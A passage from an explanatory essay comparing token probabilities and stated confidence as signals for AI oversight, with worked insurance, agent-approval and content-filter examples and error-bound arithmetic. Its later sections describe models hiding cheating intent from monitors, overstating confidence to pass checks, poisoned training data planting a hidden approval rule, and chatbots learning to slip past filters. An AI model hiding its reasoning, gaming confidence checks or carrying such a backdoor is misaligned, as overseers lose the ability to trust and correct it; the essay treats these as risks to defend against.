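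The formula lowered the probability from 0.85 to 0.088 in case A and 0.13 in case B. The sentence does follow in case A, so the sub-questions corrected a mistake there, but it doesn't follow in case B, where they turned a right answer into a confident error. The breakdown still shows the auditor where to look. `semantic_entail`, which asks roughly the original question, wrongly got 0.90 in case B and had the largest effect on the result.

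Auditors also need the full text of each question, because the names alone don't explain the breakdown. A flipped negation would normally be a reason to think that a sentence doesn't follow, yet `negation_flip` counts towards "it follows". The question may have the opposite wording, or the formula may be compensating for overlap between sub-questions. When Sun and colleagues refitted the formula on ten different samples of the data, only five to seven of the ten weights kept the same sign. An explanation such as "the negation counted against this claim" could therefore reverse after a refit, even though the model hadn't changed.

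Besides requiring extra calls and often giving a weaker ranking, these explanations may lead reviewers who also see them to check less, as people did with the scored steps in the medical experiment.

Sun and colleagues don't claim that the logged reasons are faithful explanations of the scores. A reason can still be useful to an auditor if it points to facts in the file. An insurer could ask the model whether the treatment took place while the policy was in force, and have it log the dates of both. The auditor can then check whether the dates justify the decision, even if they didn't influence the score. To test whether they did, the auditor can change the treatment date to one outside the policy period and run the sub-question again.

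## Which signal should carry a safety decision

The errors that matter most in a safety decision are the ones a score lets through unchecked, such as a payment that runs without review or a harmful reply that gets past a filter. Some researchers prefer token probabilities for these decisions, some prefer stated confidence, and some combine the two. Others would rely on neither without a separately trained estimator or an outside check.

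### The case for token probabilities

One argument for token probabilities is that they sometimes rank answers much better than stated confidence does, as on the medical exam used by Bentegeac and colleagues. Another is that developers train models to write text that people like, and a stated confidence is text. Models aren't rewarded for how their token probabilities look to a reader, so training is less likely to push those probabilities towards what a user or supervisor wants to see.

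This seems right, but training still affects token probabilities, even if less directly. It doesn't push them to be persuasive, but rewarding correct answers still pushes them towards 1.

The argument also assumes that token probabilities are the better guide to what goes on inside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports an experiment that can test this. Four models first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions with no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the temperature-scaled probability of the chosen option and, in a separate call, asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer on the ten-phrase scale. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. A signal that reflects what governs the model's behaviour should predict which questions the model declines.

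The table shows how well each signal predicted right answers, measured by AUROC, and abstention, measured by a pseudo-R². The pseudo-R² is 0 when the predictors explain nothing and rises as they explain more. Every column includes controls such as question difficulty.

| Model | AUROC: token | AUROC: stated | Abstention: controls only | With token | With stated | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
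| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

The token score was better than the stated number at ranking right answers above wrong ones for all four models. The size of its lead is uncertain, because the paper also reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token score on its calibration questions and doesn't explain the difference. At predicting abstention, the token score was clearly better only for DeepSeek and clearly worse for Gemma. Using both signals worked better than using either alone for every model. The stated number therefore adds information about what the model will do, even though it is a worse guide to whether the answer is right.

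The token score also needed its correction. Without temperature scaling it explained little more than the controls did, at 0.043 to 0.091.

These results favour the token score for overseers who want to know whether an answer is right. They don't support ignoring stated confidence, particularly for predicting whether the model will abstain. The questions were short and factual, and the models answered without reasoning, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

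A further experiment showed that an intervention can raise a model's confidence and its token scores without adding to its knowledge. The researchers found a direction in Gemma's internal activations that separates high-confidence questions from low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted it while the model responded to 500 other questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence one. The token probabilities of the real options rose as abstention fell, but accuracy on the answered questions dropped from 59.2% to 53.7%.

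### The case for stated confidence

The main argument for stated confidence is that it is always available. *I-CALM* uses it because two of the three models in its main comparison, GPT-5 mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, gave no usable token probabilities. The paper doesn't assume that stated confidence faithfully reflects a model's uncertainty. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini got 53% of its answers wrong when it answered almost everything. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence cut this to 32%. For Gemini, keeping 71% of the answers cut the error rate from 44% to 33%. Stated confidence is therefore a useful filter, but about a third of the remaining answers are still wrong, which is too many to let an agent act on them unattended.

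Stated confidence can also cover a whole answer, whereas a token score describes only the wording or the last few tokens. For example, a user can ask a model for the chance that a ten-step plan will work, or that a claims manager would overturn a decision.

The third argument for stated confidence is that developers can improve it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training shifted a model's mistakes from confident to uncertain without harming its reasoning. This makes a confidence threshold more useful, because confident errors pass it. Such training doesn't always work. An attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how consistently it answers gave a negative result in its pre-registered test, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the later success as a post-hoc rescue.

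The main objection to relying on stated confidence is that text in the prompt can easily change it. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) improved the calibration of stated confidence by rewriting the prompt, without access to the weights. That helps an operator, but text from a customer, a claimant or a web page might also change the stated confidence.

### Combining them, and reviewing disagreements

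In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two signals in seven models that read images. On each of three general benchmarks, the token score ranked answers better than stated confidence for all seven models. On MMMU-Pro, a hard exam across many professional subjects, stated confidence ranked them better for several open-weight models. For InternVL2.5-4B, the token score had an AUROC of 0.32 on that exam, far worse than chance, while stated confidence had 0.78. An operator who chose a signal for one of these models using the general benchmarks would have chosen the worse one for MMMU-Pro.

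They therefore use a logistic regression with non-negative weights to combine five inputs into one score: the token score, the stated score, how closely these agree, how far the top option leads the next, and how concentrated the probabilities are. A final shift makes the average score equal the model's accuracy, which an operator in production can only estimate from labelled cases.

The combined score was usually much better calibrated than either signal but not reliably better at ranking. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-8B's ECE fell from 0.419 with the better single signal to 0.024 with the combined score, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.70 to 0.60. Across the five open-weight models and the other five benchmarks, the combined score's AUROC was higher than the better single signal's in 13 of 25 comparisons, lower in 10 and the same in two. An operator with labelled cases for fitting the combination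 can use them to recalibrate one signal instead and get most of the benefit with less effort.

Disagreement between the signals could still be a reason for review, though Dang and colleagues didn't test this rule. In the insurance example, 800 claims pass the token threshold of 0.95, and 70 of them are wrong. Suppose 100 of the 800 have a stated confidence of only 0.55, and 30 of those 100 are wrong. If reviewers take those 100 as well, the other 700 claims go through with 40 errors, a risk of 5.7%.

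Any rule that sends more claims to reviewers lowers the number of errors, so this rule should be compared with sending 100 other claims. The 300 claims with a token score of 0.95 are wrong 20% of the time, so reviewing 100 of them at random would catch 20 errors and leave a risk of 7.1%. Disagreement helps here because the disputed claims are wrong 30% of the time. If they were wrong less than 20% of the time, the rule would catch fewer errors than random review.

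The rule also needs two signals with separate sources. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an earlier method that trains stated confidence towards token probabilities. After such training, the signals agree because one was trained to follow the other, and the provider of a closed model may not say whether it used such training.

### Relying on neither alone

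Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that prompting isn't enough for good calibration. They found that fine-tuning a model on about a thousand graded answers gave better confidence estimates than the usual methods. *ConfTuner* applies a similar idea to a closed model by using Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends using fast models built for decision-making in safety filters, resource allocation and escalation. It argues that a language model's logits aren't designed to express uncertainty about a decision, and that its stated confidence is unreliable and changes with the prompt.

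The advantage of a separate estimator is that its developer can train it solely to predict errors, without trading this off against helpfulness. But it needs labelled cases, and its calibration can get much worse when the cases change, as happened with Damani and colleagues' classifier. The other signals share these weaknesses, so an estimator needs testing just as they do.

A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment is better than either signal, where one exists. If the insurer's database shows that a policy had lapsed before the treatment date, the claim should go to a reviewer no matter how confident the model is.

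### Whether a monitored signal should stay out of training

In September 2026 OpenAI said that its automated graders don't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The usual reason for such a rule is that a model penalized for its written reasoning may learn to change the reasoning without changing its behavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a model penalized for thoughts about cheating on programming tasks often kept cheating but hid its intent.

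The case for keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward doesn't carry over to stated confidence, even if an overseer relies on it, for two reasons. First, where a program can mark answers, a proper scoring rule can reward accurate confidence numbers, but no comparable rule rewards honest reasoning. Second, leaving the number out of the reward doesn't keep it informative. When Ma and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the stated score's AUROC fell almost to chance.

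If training rewards a model for getting past a confidence check, the model learns to overstate its confidence, just as a model learns to hide thoughts that lower its reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task, and an action runs only if the agent states a confidence of at least 0.90. Otherwise the attempt ends and earns nothing. For an action with a 60% chance of success, stating 0.60 earns 0 and stating 0.90 earns 0.6 on average. Adding a Brier reward hardly helps, because overstating by 0.30 lowers that reward by only 0.09 on average, so the model still learns to state 0.90. A developer can avoid this by applying the threshold only in deployment, not in training.

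*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) defines a confidence signal by both how software reads out the score and how training affects it. A provider can tell an overseer that no reward acts on the stated number, but can't say this of the token score, because any reward for an answer changes it. A separate estimator that developers fit after training and never use as a reward is probably the closest match to a chain of thought hidden from graders.

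### What neither signal measures

Both signals estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, not whether the model is being honest. Suppose someone slips thousands of examples into the insurer's training data in which the model approves every claim from one clinic. Training would push the probability of "approve" for that clinic to nearly 1. The model's stated confidence would probably be high too, because the same weights evaluate the answer. This is an inference from how training works, not an experimental result, but it is hard to see what would push either score down.

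The usual tests would miss it. If the clinic sends five of every 1,000 claims and the model wrongly approves all five at 0.99, risk rises by half a percentage point and the ECE by about 0.005. The threshold also keeps reviewers from seeing the five claims, because those claims have the highest scores.

A model that misleads on purpose poses the same problem. It may assign high token probabilities to a false sentence, and it can state any level of confidence.

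We also shouldn't assume that a model's activations indicate whether its answer is correct more reliably than its confidence scores do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that a classifier trained on Gemma's activations just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. The classifier also didn't help predict when the model would abstain, beyond what the two confidence scores already predicted.

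To find false answers that a model gives with high confidence, an operator needs information from outside the model. It can come from records, another model trained on different data, or people who check a random sample of accepted cases, including those with the highest scores.

### Choosing a signal and setting the threshold

An operator should start by listing the signals available for the exact model and setting it will use. Besides token probabilities and stated confidence, these may include agreement among repeated answers, a separate estimator and outside records. If the provider can withdraw access to token probabilities, the operator needs a fallback.

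The next step is to fix the protocol: the prompt, the reply format, the sampling settings, how token probabilities are combined, and how replies without a readable number are handled. Any comparison is valid only for that protocol. An operator that tunes the prompt on labelled cases to improve the confidence signal needs fresh cases for the steps that follow.

Then the operator scores labelled cases from its own deployment with every signal on the list. It compares their coverage, the share of cases each would automate, at a level of risk it can accept, since a better AUROC doesn't always mean more automated cases. If signals perform equally well, the operator can choose between them by cost and access.

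The threshold needs a bound on the error rate, because the rate in a sample may be low by luck. If the true error rate among accepted cases is $r$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ of them is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 accepted cases and no errors, the true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If errors do turn up, the bound is higher:

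| Errors found | 300 accepted cases | 1,000 accepted cases | 3,000 accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.77% | 0.26% |

In the insurance example, the 500 claims with the highest token scores contained 10 errors. The observed risk is 2%, but the upper bound on the risk is 3.4%.

The bound assumes that the operator chose the threshold before looking at these cases. Someone who tries 20 thresholds and keeps one that shows no errors has partly selected for luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, and a 1% bound then requires about 600 error-free cases instead of 300. The cases must also be independent. Thirty claims from one family provide much less evidence than thirty from different families.

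### When conditions change

A threshold can stop working even if the model stays the same. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with only six. With a stated-confidence threshold of 0.71, the error rate among accepted answers was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with six, while the share of answers accepted fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. In this test the threshold sent more cases to review and kept the error rate steady, as an operator would want. But the second run had only 161 accepted answers, so its true error rate could be from about 6% to 15%.

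Ortiz reads the results more pessimistically, because average stated confidence fell by only 3.3% when two thirds of the frames were removed. But confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames. Without a threshold, the share of wrong answers rose by 3.8 points, from 23.6% to 27.4%, and stated confidence fell by a similar 2.8 points, from 0.832 to 0.804. In the paper's example of overconfidence, the model answers wrongly with a confidence of 0.70, so a threshold of 0.71 would have blocked that answer.

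The evidence against the token score is stronger. Ortiz collected it in separate calls that asked only for a letter, and also tried showing only the first or second half of each video:

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 0.872 |

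When half the video was missing, accuracy fell by four to five points, but average token confidence fell by at most one. An operator watching only that average would have missed the drop in accuracy.

An operator should therefore track coverage and average confidence, which need no labels, and have people check a random sample of accepted cases. Suppose the error rate is normally 1%, and the operator investigates whenever 100 checked cases contain three or more errors. This rule would catch a rise to 5% about 88% of the time and raise a false alarm about 8% of the time. After changing the model version, prompt or quantization level, the operator should repeat the whole test before letting the system handle any cases alone.

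### A closed reasoning model that approves an agent's actions

Suppose a company's agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, including 1,000 irreversible payments or deletions. A closed reasoning model such as GPT-6 Astra approves or rejects each one. The company has no access to the model's token probabilities, but it can use stated confidence, agreement among repeated runs, a second provider's model and its own records.

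The confidence request should go in a separate call that shows the proposed action and the relevant records but omits the agent's argument for the action, since persuasive text could raise the stated confidence. Software should then apply the threshold, because instructing the model to abstain below a certain confidence is less reliable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested such instructions with different thresholds. When its calibrated token confidence was 80%, a model that followed the instruction exactly would be equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 80%. At that same confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to do either at a threshold of 46%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. Gemma mostly ignored the instruction until the researchers reworded it.

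The company should also expect the score to reflect the type of task more than the individual action. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that calibration training mainly improved predictions of which tasks the agent would complete. The AUROC for these predictions rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only one variant's gain was statistically significant. There was little reliable gain in distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such a score can help decide which kinds of work to give the agent, but it is weaker at catching one bad payment among many routine ones.

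How far to automate actions that nobody can undo depends on the highest error rate the evidence still allows. If 300 approved payments and deletions contained no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 1%, or up to ten wrong actions a month if all 1,000 went through. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error, so people would have to check every action for three months. Most companies will do better to have a person review large payments, set spending limits, keep backups, and use confidence only to add reviews. A high score should never override a rule that blocks an action.

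For the 9,000 reversible actions, a stated-confidence threshold with regular checks seems reasonable. Averaging stated confidence with agreement between two runs probably improves the ranking, as it did for the open-weight models that Del and colleagues tested.

### An open-weight classifier

Suppose the same company uses an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model to label each reply from its customer chatbot "allow" or "block". The classifier writes its label without reasoning first, so a natural score is the probability of "block" divided by the combined probability of "block" and "allow". This score takes little compute, no provider can withdraw access to it, and supervised fine-tuning on the company's own labels should keep it fairly well calibrated. Stated confidence is still worth including in the first test, because the token score isn't always the better signal.

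Harmful replies are rare, so a filter is hard to test on a random sample. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 allowed replies has a 74% chance of containing no harmful ones, even if the filter blocks nothing. The company therefore needs two samples, one of harmful replies and one of harmless replies. If the filter blocks all of 300 harmful replies, it misses fewer than about 1% of harmful replies of that kind. The harmless sample shows how many replies the filter blocks by mistake. The company has to add new kinds of attack to the harmful sample as they appear, because the 1% bound covers only replies like the ones in the sample.

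The company may also want to use the filter's score as a reward when it trains the chatbot. The chatbot would then learn to write replies that the filter allows, including harmful ones it misses, so the company would need a second filter that isn't used in training. The company should retest the threshold when it updates the chatbot, as well as when it replaces the filter, because each update changes the replies the filter has to judge.
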